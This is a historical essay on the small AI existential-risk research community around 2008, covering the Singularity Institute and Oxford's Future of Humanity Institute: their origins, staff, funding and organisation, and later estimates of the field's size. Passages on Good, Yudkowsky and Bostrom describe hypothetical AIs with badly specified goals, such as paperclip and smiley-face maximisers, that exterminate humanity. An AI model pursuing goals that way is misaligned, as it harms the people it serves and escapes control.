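# The AI existential-risk research community around 2008: its size, organisation and influence

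## Where the idea and its first groups came from

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a disaster that permanently and drastically curtails what humanity could become. A large asteroid impact is the standard example. Around 2008 a few people argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) was also an existential risk, and even fewer did paid research on it. Most of these researchers worked at one of two organisations. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a charity in California, set up in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University, open from 2005 to April 2024.

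They worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Nobody had built one, and the AI programs of 2008 each did one job, such as playing chess or filtering spam. The Singularity Institute's researchers expected that an AGI could improve its own design, and they used the name "Friendly AI" for a self-improving AI whose goals stay good for humanity. Both institutes grew out of transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to extend human lives and abilities. The Singularity Institute's main thinker was enthusiastic about AI before he came to fear it.

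### From Good's machine to the mailing lists

The core argument dates from 1965 and belongs to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, quote it in full. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. So the machine could design a better machine than people can, its successor could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this runaway process an intelligence explosion. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, he wrote, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He did not say how to make it docile, and that question became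 the Singularity Institute's subject. (How fast the explosion would go is a separate matter, and people in the field were still fighting over it in 2008.)

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, gave the idea its popular name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he used "singularity" for the point past which our present models of the world stop working. He noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had used the word decades earlier, but thought von Neumann still meant ordinary technical progress. Vinge saw an intellect greater than ours as the essence of the singularity, and wrote plainly that human extinction was one possible result. Others drew a happier conclusion from the same premises. The futurist Ray Kurzweil forecast a singularity in 2045 and expected people to keep control of it. The astronomer Martin Rees placed both men on the visionary fringe, or past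 it. Burden and colleagues think his scepticism was reasonable, since nobody at that stage had a formal framework or observations to support such large claims.

The people who took Vinge seriously found one another through the email list of the Extropians, an online transhumanist community. The list opened in 1991. The group's name plays on "entropy", the natural tendency toward decay, which they hoped living beings could defy. Those who joined in the 1990s included Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosophy student; Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist; Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier worked on AI for Lockheed and NASA; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American teenager who had left school to teach himself. Yudkowsky and Bostrom often corresponded, according to Ough's book *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025).

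In 1998 Hanson asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's essay. Thirteen did, including Yudkowsky. Vinge replied, and the argument then moved to the Extropian mailing list. Yudkowsky thought that one commentator, the Extropian philosopher Max More, had badly underestimated how different an AI would be from a human, and he began a long document to explain why. "Coding a Transhuman AI" became the technical basis of the institute he founded two years later. In February 2000 he also opened his own list, SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", for people who wanted to discuss superintelligent AI without first having to defend the topic.

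### The Singularity Institute and Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky had read Vinge as a boy and immediately decided what to do with his life. At this stage he wanted a superintelligence (a mind much smarter than the best human minds in nearly every field) as soon as possible, and he did not much mind which one. The Institute began with his reasons for wanting this, and its later work is largely a reply to them.

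Yudkowsky reconstructed the argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). The argument was that life either has a meaning or has none. If it has none, every outcome has a utility of zero, so a rational person can ignore this possibility when comparing actions. We should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though we do not know what it is. People have argued about that for 2,500 years without settling it, so the sensible thing is to build a mind clever enough to find out. If someone objects that this mind would exterminate us, the reply is that either exterminating us is the right thing to do, or nothing is right or wrong and the objector has no grounds for complaint.

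Yudkowsky later found many flaws in this argument. He had treated utility as a substance that outcomes contain, but only the differences between outcomes matter, so the cancelling trick works just as well if everything is worth 100. His more damaging mistake was to assume, without noticing, that a line of reasoning able to compel any mind to act would be the same thing that people mean by "right". Without that premise, a machine might understand human morality perfectly and have no reason to act on it.

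Yudkowsky (2008) recalls in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that he had wanted to try every method at once, openly, on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In January 2000 he published a version of this programme, *The Plan to Singularity*, with a note that he intended to spend his life making it real.

Yudkowsky had money and an organisation within months. In May 2000, at a meeting of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel talked with him about starting an organisation for the purpose, and the three founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July. The Institute first stated its main purpose in its annual tax return, the Form 990, as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a volunteer chronology that quotes these returns. In July 2001 the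 Institute announced that it was developing its own programming language, Flare, to help build this AI, but it cancelled the project in 2003.

The word "Friendly" in that sentence mattered less then than it would later. In June 2001 Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, a long treatment of the design an AI would need in order to be benevolent. But he still regarded Friendliness as a backup, in case morality turned out not to be something a superintelligence would discover for itself. By his account in *Fighting a Rearguard Action*, having the backup let him give up his old belief gradually, at 10% doubt and then 20%, without reconsidering the Institute's plan to start coding once it had the funds.

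This ended when Yudkowsky arrived at an abstraction. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes writing a paper in 2002 about how natural selection had produced human intelligence. A reader, Emil Gilliam, objected that the AI in it looked a lot like a person. Meanwhile, Yudkowsky was trying to write a science-fiction story about a physical device that forces a chosen outcome to happen without any thinking. He asked what human thought, natural selection and the device had in common, and concluded that each squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible. He called anything that does this an optimization process.

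On this view, a powerful AI consists of a model that links actions to outcomes and a function that ranks the outcomes. With a different function, the same AI would fill space with paperclips as readily as it would cure diseases, and greater intelligence would only make it better at doing so. He then re-examined the goal system he had designed in 1997 and concluded that, to the extent that it did anything coherent, it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

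The date is a little uncertain, and Yudkowsky warned that he was no longer sure of the order of events or even the year. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) puts the realisation in late 2002, while *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (Yudkowsky and Ruby), an index page to these posts, puts the last step in 2003. The whole account is Yudkowsky's memory of his own conversion, which he told partly to teach how people ought to change their minds.

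In September 1998, Yudkowsky told the Extropian list in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that superintelligent beings might take humans apart for spare atoms, although his 2008 posts describe his younger self as taking for granted that AI carried no danger. He was "still sure" that these beings would be ethical, and wrote that his commitment to building them hardly varied whether he put the chance of such outcomes at 0% or at 90%. So he had already considered that AI might kill everyone before 2002, when he first considered that it might do so for no good reason.

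By 2004 Yudkowsky's writing had changed markedly. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes an AI that is trained to make people smile and ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces, and it calls wiping out the human species the "easier problem" compared with building a Friendly AI. It proposes that a Friendly AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, wherever their wishes would then agree. Burden and colleagues note that this leaves much open, including how much agreement is enough.

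He also stopped proposing to write code and said that he did not yet know how. He recalled in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that few admissions damaged a person's standing more among would-be AGI builders. In April 2003 he told the SL4 list that the Institute needed an executive director and some extremely bright programmers, and that he hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book about rationality. Tyler Emerson joined as executive director in March 2004. The Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, and the investor Peter Thiel began to support it the following winter.

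The Institute's official purpose changed more slowly. According to Timelines, the Institute said until 2006 that it would create a Friendly, self-improving AI, although its chief thinker had decided about four years earlier that he was not ready to. From 2007 to 2009 its stated purpose was "to develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", as well as to support research and foster a community of researchers. In 2010 this became to develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, and to improve humanity's chance of surviving future technology in general.

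Tax forms are weak evidence of what an organisation does, and Burden and colleagues say it is unclear exactly when the Institute turned from building advanced AI to making it safe. But the form does match some of what the Institute was doing in 2008. The AGI developer Ben Goertzel was then its director of research, and a grant from the Institute had just helped to start OpenCog, his open-source AGI project. The Institute also employed a man who thought that nobody should be writing AGI code yet.

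### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom pursued the same interests at a university. In 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which aimed to make transhumanism more academically respectable than it was on the mailing lists. By 2001 he was writing about existential risks, including machine intelligence and nanotechnology, and by 2003 he had a postdoctoral post in Oxford's philosophy faculty. That year he also published the thought experiment of an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and which converts the Earth into a factory for them. He and Yudkowsky had reached much the same view of what an AI with a badly specified goal could do.

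FHI was founded with money from the technology entrepreneur James Martin. Ough writes that Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, told Bostrom that Martin meant to fund research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. According to institute lore, he won Martin over at a dinner, though Bostrom remembers no single turning point. Martin gave the money in 2005, and a small part of it paid for FHI. Sandberg came for an interview that July and started work in January 2006, so he and Bostrom, both old Extropians, now held Oxford posts.

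The early FHI worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, according to Ough, whose account draws on interviews with Bostrom and Sandberg. This work included a European Union project on improving cognition. A workshop on whole-brain emulation, the copying of a human mind into a computer, led to an influential paper. The institute also studied catastrophes, and in 2008 Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume on dangers from asteroids to totalitarianism. Yudkowsky wrote two of its chapters, one of them on AI. Bostrom and his colleagues turned to AI in earnest only in the early 2010s. Burden and colleagues describe FHI as a centre for the study of threats from advanced AI, among other large questions, which fits its later years better than its first ones.

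### AI research in 2008

Judging by progress in AI, they had little reason to turn sooner. The methods behind today's systems existed in 2008 but did not yet work well. Neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn from examples, were decades old. Burden and colleagues recount that hardware did not let researchers make these networks large and many-layered enough to succeed at recognising images until around 2012. This approach, called deep learning, then succeeded at much else. The computing power used in leading AI systems doubled roughly every two years until about 2010, then about every six months over the next five years. Ough calls the whole period before this revival an "AI winter", meaning a stretch of disappointment and thin funding.

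Human-level AI had a correspondingly small place in universities. The standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, did not mention Friendly AI until its third edition, in December 2009. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had read Yudkowsky and Hanson's blog for two years when he explained, in *The Singularity Is Far*, why he did not spend his life worrying about the subject. His first reason was that researchers could not yet answer far easier questions that come before it. That was a fair reason for a scientist to work on those questions first, but it left open what would happen if somebody built human-level AI without answering them.

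Outside the universities, a few AGI enthusiasts were trying to build AGI. Some had raised venture capital by promising returns within five years, according to Yudkowsky, who had spent years arguing with such people and usually failed to persuade them. Two AGI researchers replied in the comments under that post. Goertzel told him that he was less unusual than he supposed, since a fair share of academic AI was already theoretical work by people who did not feel ready to build anything. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, wrote that Yudkowsky's group was one small group among many around the world, and that it had chosen a more difficult version of the problem and ruled out some of the methods. Legg thought the group would probably not build AGI first, in which case its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity.

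## How many people there were, and how much money

In 2008 about eight people held research or management posts at the Singularity Institute and FHI. Only Yudkowsky clearly had a full-time job researching the dangers of AI, and he spent much of that year writing blog essays on rationality. Including volunteers, students and academics with other jobs, roughly 25 to 30 people were seriously engaged with the problem. The two institutes together took in about $1.3 million in 2009, the nearest year with usable figures for both, and probably spent no more than a third of it on AI.

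These numbers are rough. The Singularity Institute's staff list for 2008 was reconstructed from job titles, papers and later announcements, so it may omit one or two people.

### The people with salaries

| Person | Post in 2008 | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Research fellow, Singularity Institute | Friendly AI; essays on rationality |
| Ben Goertzel | Director of research, Singularity Institute | Building AGI |
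| Tyler Emerson | Executive director, Singularity Institute | Management |
| Nick Bostrom | Director, FHI | Existential risk, human enhancement, methods for thinking about both |
| Anders Sandberg | Research fellow, FHI | Cognitive enhancement, brain emulation, catastrophic risk |
| Rebecca Roache | Research fellow, FHI | Ethics of human enhancement |
| Rafaela Hillerbrand | Research fellow, FHI, until October | Decisions under risk and uncertainty |
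| Nicholas Shackel | Research fellow, FHI | Theoretical ethics |

Hardly anyone in the table worked on AI risk full time. Emerson's job was to run an organisation. Goertzel wanted to build AGI, so he counts only if trying to build a safe one is research on the risk, and it is unclear how much of his time the Institute paid for. Yudkowsky is the only other candidate, and even his case is doubtful, because in 2008 he was writing for Overcoming Bias, the group blog that FHI had helped to start in November 2006, mostly about errors of human reasoning. This writing was part of his plan to attract programmers, which is a fair reason to count it, but it was more recruitment than research.

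A better record of the Singularity Institute's staff dates from February 2011, when Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed several people there and published his notes. The Institute then had four full-time employees: Yudkowsky; Michael Vassar, the president; Amy Willey, the chief operating officer; and Anna Salamon, who was working with Carl Shulman to get the group's ideas into academic journals. Vassar had replaced Emerson at the start of 2009, as he announced in MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (2009). Only two of the four employees were researchers, and Yudkowsky was busy turning his blog essays into two books on rationality. Since the Institute had grown over the previous two years, it is unlikely to have had more full-time researchers in 2008.

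Nobody at FHI worked only on AI. Sandberg (2024) writes in his final report on the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, that AI was already among the risks that worried its members most, but FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers only in 2011 and 2012.

FHI had a research staff of four or five in its early years, including its director, Bostrom. Sandberg remembers only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, but *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, an online chronology, lists four research fellows for the same period: Sandberg from January 2006, Roache from some time in 2006, and Hillerbrand and Shackel from that December. Hillerbrand left in October 2008, which leaves three at the end of the year if Roache and Shackel were both still there. Roache probably was, since a 2008 photograph shows her at an FHI workshop on catastrophic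 risk, but the chronology gives no leaving date for Shackel. Sandberg may also have been giving a typical figure rather than a count for a particular month.

Their jobs were broad. When FHI advertised for another research fellow, *PostDoc with Nick Bostrom at Oxford* (2009) listed four areas of work: global catastrophic risks, methods of reasoning, the impacts of future technologies, and the ethics of human enhancement. AI fell under at least two of these, but the advertisement did not mention it. The fellow would also help Bostrom with his research and do examining and administrative work for the philosophy faculty.

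Some of the fellows had little to do with existential risk. Roache worked on enhancement and Shackel on ethical theory. Hillerbrand had a clearer connection to the subject, because she and Bostrom organised a workshop on it in the autumn of 2007. Sandberg wrote about many things, and in 2012 a member of the Singularity Institute remarked, in a LessWrong post on *room for more funding at the future of humanity*, that Sandberg seemed to work on existential risk less often than Bostrom and Armstrong did. Only Bostrom, Sandberg, Hillerbrand and Yudkowsky can be shown to have studied existential risk for pay, with AI as one topic among several. The total rises to eight if we include everyone on the staff of either institute.

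Headcounts like these exaggerate the effort, since most of the eight gave AI only part of their time. People who measure the field today use full-time equivalents (FTEs), in which two half-time workers count as one. Any figure for FHI is a guess, but if five of its staff gave AI between a tenth and a quarter of their time, they amounted to between 0.5 and 1.25 FTEs. Yudkowsky adds one more, and Goertzel and Emerson might together add another on a generous view of their work. That puts the two institutes' paid work on AI risk in 2008 at between 1.5 and 3 FTEs.

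### The people without salaries

Some very committed people took no salary from either institute. Until early 2009 Vassar was the chief strategist of a company that licensed music online. He had supported the Singularity Institute since its founding, and he played a large part in arranging the matching funds for its 2007 fundraising drive. Hanson was by now a professor, and his title at FHI, "research associate", suggests an unpaid position. Shulman was listed as a contributor to Overcoming Bias soon after it opened.

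*SIAI* (2011), an examination of the Singularity Institute's finances by someone unconnected to it, lists the papers and talks that the institute's fellows produced in 2009. Apart from Yudkowsky and Goertzel, the list includes nine people: Salamon, Shulman, Steve Rayhawk, Tom McCabe, Rolf Nelson, Michael Anissimov, Henrik Jonsson, Nick Tarleton and Peter de Blanc. Vassar and Hanson bring the total to eleven.

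Several of them were neither clearly paid nor clearly unpaid. The Institute ran its first summer internships in 2008, and in 2009 it started a Visiting Fellows programme, which brought in students to write papers and talks. By early 2011 the fellows were getting room and board. At least some also got $1,500 a month, though Karnofsky's notes are inconsistent about whether all of them did or only three. This arrangement was somewhere between volunteering and an ordinary research job, and counting the fellows as staff would make the Institute look two or three times as large as it was.

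Katja Grace, who later surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field, came from outside this circle. In 2008 she tried to contact Yudkowsky for a clearer explanation of why someone should devote so much of their life to AI risk. In 2009, still not very convinced, she stayed for a few months with people who worried about it and argued a lot with a handful of them. She recalls about twenty such people in the southern San Francisco Bay Area, and many more who commented on the relevant blogs.

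Her twenty must include most of the fellows and the Institute's own staff, so we cannot simply add them to the eleven names above. But her figure leaves out Oxford and people such as Hanson who lived elsewhere. Twenty people in California, four or five at FHI and a few others give the total of 25 to 30. This total is uncertain because it relies on one person's memory, many years later, of a place she was visiting. It also describes 2009, by which time Yudkowsky had started LessWrong, a community blog on rationality, and the fellows had begun to arrive, so the figure for 2008 was probably a little lower. Any such total depends on what "seriously engaged" means, and would be much larger if it included every regular commenter on the blogs.

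The count depends heavily on who is included. There was one full-time AI-risk researcher, but at least four people were paid to think about existential risk, or eight counting the whole staff of both institutes. Including people who were unpaid at least triples the count again. Statements that "a handful" of people worked on AI risk in 2008 are right about those with salaries but too low for everyone who was trying to help.

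### The Singularity Institute's income

Most of the Singularity Institute's donations in 2007 came from three people, who gave $323,000 in total. Peter Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. *SIAI*, which examines the Institute's tax returns for 2002 to 2009, says that its author had expected a broad base of small donors and was badly wrong.

The Institute took in more than it spent in each of those years except 2008, when the deficit seems to have come from spending the 2007 surplus rather than from financial trouble. Income then rose quickly. Willey told Karnofsky by email that gross receipts (all income before costs) were $631,794 in 2009. In 2010 the Institute had revenue of $914,898 and spent $644,669, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of charity tax returns.

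Besides donations, the Institute had income from the Singularity Summit, a public conference on the future of technology that it had run since 2006. Entry was free at first, and the 2007 event cost the Institute $101,577. From 2008 the Institute charged for tickets and took sponsorship, and by 2010 the Summit brought in more than it cost. This income came to $158,891 in 2010, about a sixth of the total. Running the Summit used up most of it, so the Institute's research budget grew more slowly than its revenue.

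The staff's estimates in early 2011 were lower than the figures on the tax returns. They told Karnofsky that the Institute spent around $500,000 a year and had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel. His gift was between about a third and a half of the Institute's income on those estimates, and about a third of the $756,002 in contributions on the 2010 tax return, though the two periods may not match. Willey had warned that the 2010 receipts would turn out higher, and everyone agreed that the figures from the conversation would be published as rough ones. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had also become a donor by then.

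Losing one large donor would have hurt the Institute quickly. At the end of 2010 it had net assets of $439,831, enough for about eight months of spending at that year's rate. Subtracting the 2010 surplus suggests that it had only about $170,000 a year earlier, enough for roughly three months at the same rate. This was partly because it had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009.

The Institute spent much of its money on people. In early 2011 Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, Vassar $60,000, Willey $50,000 and Salamon $36,000. Yudkowsky's pay had risen by 20% in 2008 and then stayed about the same until 2010. The return for 2009 lists him at $95,000, but he explained that the payroll company had booked his first month of 2010 in the wrong year. The four salaries total $226,000, and the Visiting Fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 over a full year. Together these come to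 $406,000, a little under two-thirds of what the Institute spent in 2010.

Some supporters thought Yudkowsky's pay was high for a charity, while others thought Vassar's was too low for someone living near San Francisco. Yudkowsky argued in 2011 that a smaller income would force him to spend time and energy on getting by, and that the Institute's whole mission depended on his work. According to *SIAI*, he could have earned a fair amount more as a programmer in industry. Salamon, who worked full-time as a researcher on what she believed might be the most important problem in the world, earned $36,000, less than half of Yudkowsky's pay.

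In 2011, the Institute did not think that lack of money was holding it back. When Karnofsky asked whether substantially more funding would let it expand, it said it had no immediate plans for more. Its staff liked to keep a slight surplus in case they met an excellent person to hire. They said a project to build a Friendly AI could one day cost several million dollars a year, but only once the theoretical groundwork and the right team existed. They saw the lack of people and ideas as a more immediate problem than funding. The Institute's income was smaller in 2008, and it may have been less comfortable financially then.

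### FHI's income

The shortage of money was plainer at FHI. James Martin funded it through what was then the James Martin 21st Century School, at first for only three years. This direct funding ended in 2012, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*. Sandberg writes that Martin also spoke up for FHI on his visits to Oxford and took a special interest in its research.

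FHI's budget was £203,665 for its first year, from November 2005, and £263,113 for its second. The figure for 2008–09 takes some working out. In its annual report for the twelve months to September 2009, FHI stated that about half of its budget came from the School and about half from "a few visionary philanthropists". It gave exact amounts only for the donations:

| Donor | Amount |
|---|---|
| Philanthropist 1 | £161,308 |
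| Bright Horizons Foundation | £46,072 |
| Philanthropist 3 | £13,435 |
| Philanthropist 2 | £9,392 |
| Others | £780 |

These donations add up to £230,987. A reader on LessWrong doubled this to include the School's half, which gave a budget of about £462,000, or $711,000 at the exchange rate of the time. The estimate is rough, because "approximately half" could easily mean 45% or 55%, and donations received in one year may pay for work in the next. But it is good enough to show where the money came from. One unnamed person gave 70% of the donations, or about 35% of the budget. Together, this person and Martin's School supplied roughly 85% of FHI's income.

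FHI may not have spent £462,000. In 2006–07 it recorded spending of only £135,815, about half of its budget, although the reader who noticed this suspected that he was misreading the accounts. He estimated FHI's salaries at about £180,000 a year, based on earlier figures of around £50,000 for Bostrom and £45,000 for each research fellow, which left £280,000 unexplained. Others suggested university charges for office space, conferences, travel and pension contributions. These are all plausible, and a university institute does spend a good deal of its income on costs other than salaries.

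The fellows were paid less than £45,000, a figure that probably includes the employer's costs. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Job Announcement* for a post that ran until June 2009 listed a salary of £25,889 to £31,840 a year. The 2009 advertisement listed £28,839 to £38,757 (roughly $44,000 to $60,000). An FHI fellow therefore earned more than Salamon, about as much as Willey or Vassar, and clearly less than Yudkowsky. The job came with an Oxford affiliation but lasted only two years.

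FHI's members felt short of money throughout these years, and the shortage shaped what they studied. Sandberg describes research on less relevant topics that they did just to pay the bills. Until 2008 the staff had to write reports on enhancement for the European Union, and they tried to protect some time for the questions they cared about. According to a comment from the period, quoted in Sandberg's report, FHI lacked enough unrestricted private money and so had to "chase academic funding pots", and potential donors might then look at the less relevant work that resulted and decide not to give. Appointments suffered too, because panels that included outside faculty members wanted candidates whose output other academics could recognise.

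### The total, and the share for AI

The Singularity Institute's gross receipts for 2009 and the estimate of FHI's budget add up to $1.34 million. The total for 2008 was probably somewhat lower. The dollar value of FHI's part depends heavily on the exchange rate. At the 2007 rate of nearly two dollars to the pound, £462,000 would have been worth almost $900,000.

This is a loose upper bound on what the two institutes spent on AI risk that year. It includes ticket sales for a conference, money the Singularity Institute lost to theft, and any of FHI's budget that it did not spend. It also includes Oxford's overheads and the cost of several people who worked on the ethics of making humans smarter.

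Spending on AI research itself can be roughly estimated at $150,000 to $440,000. The low figure combines Yudkowsky's salary of $80,000 with $71,000 from FHI, assuming FHI devoted a tenth of its budget to AI. The high figure includes the same salary, but assumes that FHI devoted a quarter of its budget to AI and that the Visiting Fellows programme cost as much in 2009 as in 2011 and spent everything on AI. The assumptions about the programme are generous, since it was new and some fellows worked on other things. Neither figure includes unpaid work, which was substantial. Valuing the time of the twenty people in the South Bay at an ordinary programmer's wage would give a larger number than either institute's budget.

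Most of this money came from very few people. Thiel, Zahra and Cartmell provided most of the Singularity Institute's donations in 2007, and Martin and one anonymous philanthropist provided most of FHI's income in 2009. If any of the larger donors had stopped giving, the field could have lost one or two of its few paid researchers.

### Later counts of the field

The most detailed recent count of the field, from 2025, is about 1,100 full-time equivalents. About 600 do technical work, such as trying to understand what happens inside AI models or testing whether models resist misuse, and about 500 do other work, including policy and advocacy. A 2022 count by the same person was about 400.

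Both counts added up estimates of the number of full-time workers at every organisation known to work on AI safety, based on staff pages, LinkedIn and published research. The 2025 lists have 70 technical organisations and 49 others. The 2022 count defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, so it covers roughly the same subject that Yudkowsky and Bostrom worked on in 2008.

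Readers found several weaknesses in the count. The technical list included Apart Research twice, once with 10 workers and once with 40. Safety staff at the large AI companies are hard to count from outside because many work on safety only some of the time, and one reader thought the estimate of 30 for Google DeepMind was at least ten too low. The estimate for 2022 was 363, with a range of 140 to 761. Critics thought that this count gave nearly twice the true number of policy researchers and included forum authors already listed under their employers. The overcounts and undercounts partly cancel out. But the later version also raised the figures for past years, apparently because the counter had found people who were already in the field then, and one reader inferred that the 2025 total might still be too low by a third or more.

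The method is least reliable for the early years. The 2025 model assumes that every organisation had its present number of staff from the day it opened, so it gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. For 2015 the model gave about 50 technical FTEs. Someone who had been in the field at the time remembered 30 at most, and the person who made the count agreed that 50 was too high.

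The error grows the further back one extrapolates. The curve that best fits the 2025 data grows by 21% a year, so extending it back from 604 technical FTEs in 2025 gives about 24 for 2008, roughly ten times as many as the two institutes could have had. The 2022 model is more accurate because it assumes that organisations grow linearly from zero. From its 2022 figures of 15 researchers at the former Singularity Institute and 10 at FHI, it gives a total of about seven for 2008, which is still more than twice as many as there could have been.

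A model that starts with too high an estimate of the field's size will underestimate its growth. The field grew from three FTEs in 2008 to 1,100 in 2025, an average of about 41% a year, but the growth was uneven. Other estimates put the number of technical researchers at about 30 in 2017 and about 50 in 2020, so most of today's field arrived in the last few years.

The Singularity Institute, by then called MIRI, also grew, but much less than the field around it. It spent $5.3 million in 2022, eight times as much as in 2010, according to ProPublica. In the final version of the 2022 count, 10 of the world's 277 technical researchers worked there.

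## How the two institutes organised their work

FHI and the Singularity Institute had similar incomes in 2009 but organised their work very differently. FHI was part of Oxford's philosophy faculty. This gave Bostrom standing with scholars and officials, but it also gave the university and the grant bodies a say in whom he hired and what his staff wrote about. The Singularity Institute could work on whatever it liked, but few academics cited its papers, and it was poorly managed for several years.

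### FHI at Oxford

According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom wanted to hire clever people who knew several disciplines and were willing to work on problems that had no clear method yet. He could offer them only temporary contracts and desks in Littlegate House, an ugly office building that FHI shared with the Uehiro Centre, Oxford's centre for practical ethics. But they did not have to teach, and Bostrom tried to spare them other academic chores.

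In FHI's first progress report, in April 2006, Bostrom called the institute's research agenda "opportunistic". FHI would take up questions that analysis could help with and whose answers would do most to guide humanity. Sandberg writes that the staff regularly discussed how to set priorities and hoped to hand each topic on to others once it had matured. They were trying to start new fields of research, which suited an institute too small to do much of the research itself.

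Their first major project was ENHANCE, an EU project on human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008. FHI and the Uehiro Centre did the part on improving mental abilities, and FHI's staff also used the project to keep time free for other questions.

Enhancement was a real interest of FHI's, however, and not only a pretext. According to the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom had named it at the institute's opening as one of three lines of work, along with global catastrophic risks and better methods for thinking about very large questions. The grant therefore pulled the institute towards one of its interests and away from the others. Grants for the others would have been hard to get because, as Sandberg points out, academic funders prefer research that has a track record and clearly belongs to a discipline.

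Between November 2005 and July 2007 FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters and five books, with another 32 papers in preparation. That is about two journal papers a month from four or five salaried researchers, though unpaid associates may have written some of them. Some of FHI's output had little to do with the fate of humanity. For example, Guy Kahane of FHI co-edited a 2007 book about Wittgenstein and his interpreters.

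FHI's work on enhancement began to wind down around 2010, just as AI was becoming central. Sandberg says this was because enhancement had come to look minor beside catastrophic risks and AI. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). In January 2011 FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI and circulated an early manuscript among the participants. The end of the EU project probably contributed to the shift too, since the staff no longer had to produce reports on enhancement.

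The tension with the university lasted much longer than the EU project. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the philosophy faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". This difference mattered more as FHI grew larger than the faculty that housed it. FHI's staff invented a unit of administrative effort, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant paid into FHI's account. In late 2020 the university stopped FHI from hiring, and in April 2024 the institute closed.

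Former staff put part of the blame on FHI itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In his 2021 resignation letter to Bostrom, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, said Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Bostrom had tried to keep administration away from his researchers, and by all accounts he avoided it himself.

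### The 2008 conference, book and survey

Being based at Oxford probably helped the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) most when it wanted to bring established experts together. In July 2008 it held a four-day conference on global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of death and destruction worldwide, whether or not humanity would survive them. FHI said beforehand that it wanted to "increase academic interest in this neglected area".

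Bostrom thought the conference might be the first to cover the whole range of such risks, according to *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, a report in Reason by the magazine's science correspondent, Ronald Bailey. FHI paid Bailey's travel expenses but set no conditions on what he wrote. Bailey described the audience for the opening lecture as "small". Bostrom defended the conference's broad subject partly by arguing that the risks have causes in common. For example, a supervolcano, an asteroid strike or a nuclear war could each cool the planet disastrously. He also argued that governments could not set sensible priorities by looking at one danger at a time.

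AI took up little of the programme. The Future of Humanity Institute (2008) scheduled 21 talks, including the opening lecture, and only one had AI in its title. Yudkowsky gave it on the last morning. He was the only speaker with two talks, and his other, on the first full day, was about how to think rationally about the end of the world. The other speakers included astronomers on comets and asteroids, a virologist on the 1918 influenza pandemic, and specialists in nuclear weapons. Peter Taylor, an FHI associate who had started a network to bring scientific advice on risk to insurers, spoke about insurance. Bailey's report of Bostrom's introduction listed nuclear war, engineered plagues and nanotechnology arms races among the biggest risks, and did not mention AI.

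On the first evening FHI launched *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom had edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković. Oxford University Press published the book, and Martin Rees, who had put Vinge and Kurzweil on the visionary fringe, wrote the foreword. In 2008 the Oxford Martin School described the contributors as 25 leading experts. Yudkowsky's chapter on AI appeared alongside chapters on nuclear war and climate change, which the Singularity Institute could hardly have arranged by itself.

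The connection to transhumanism continued through the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that grew out of the movement and counted both editors among its people. In IEET's *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008), a participant described the conference as a way to bring some of the book's authors together and was pleased that CNN had covered it in advance.

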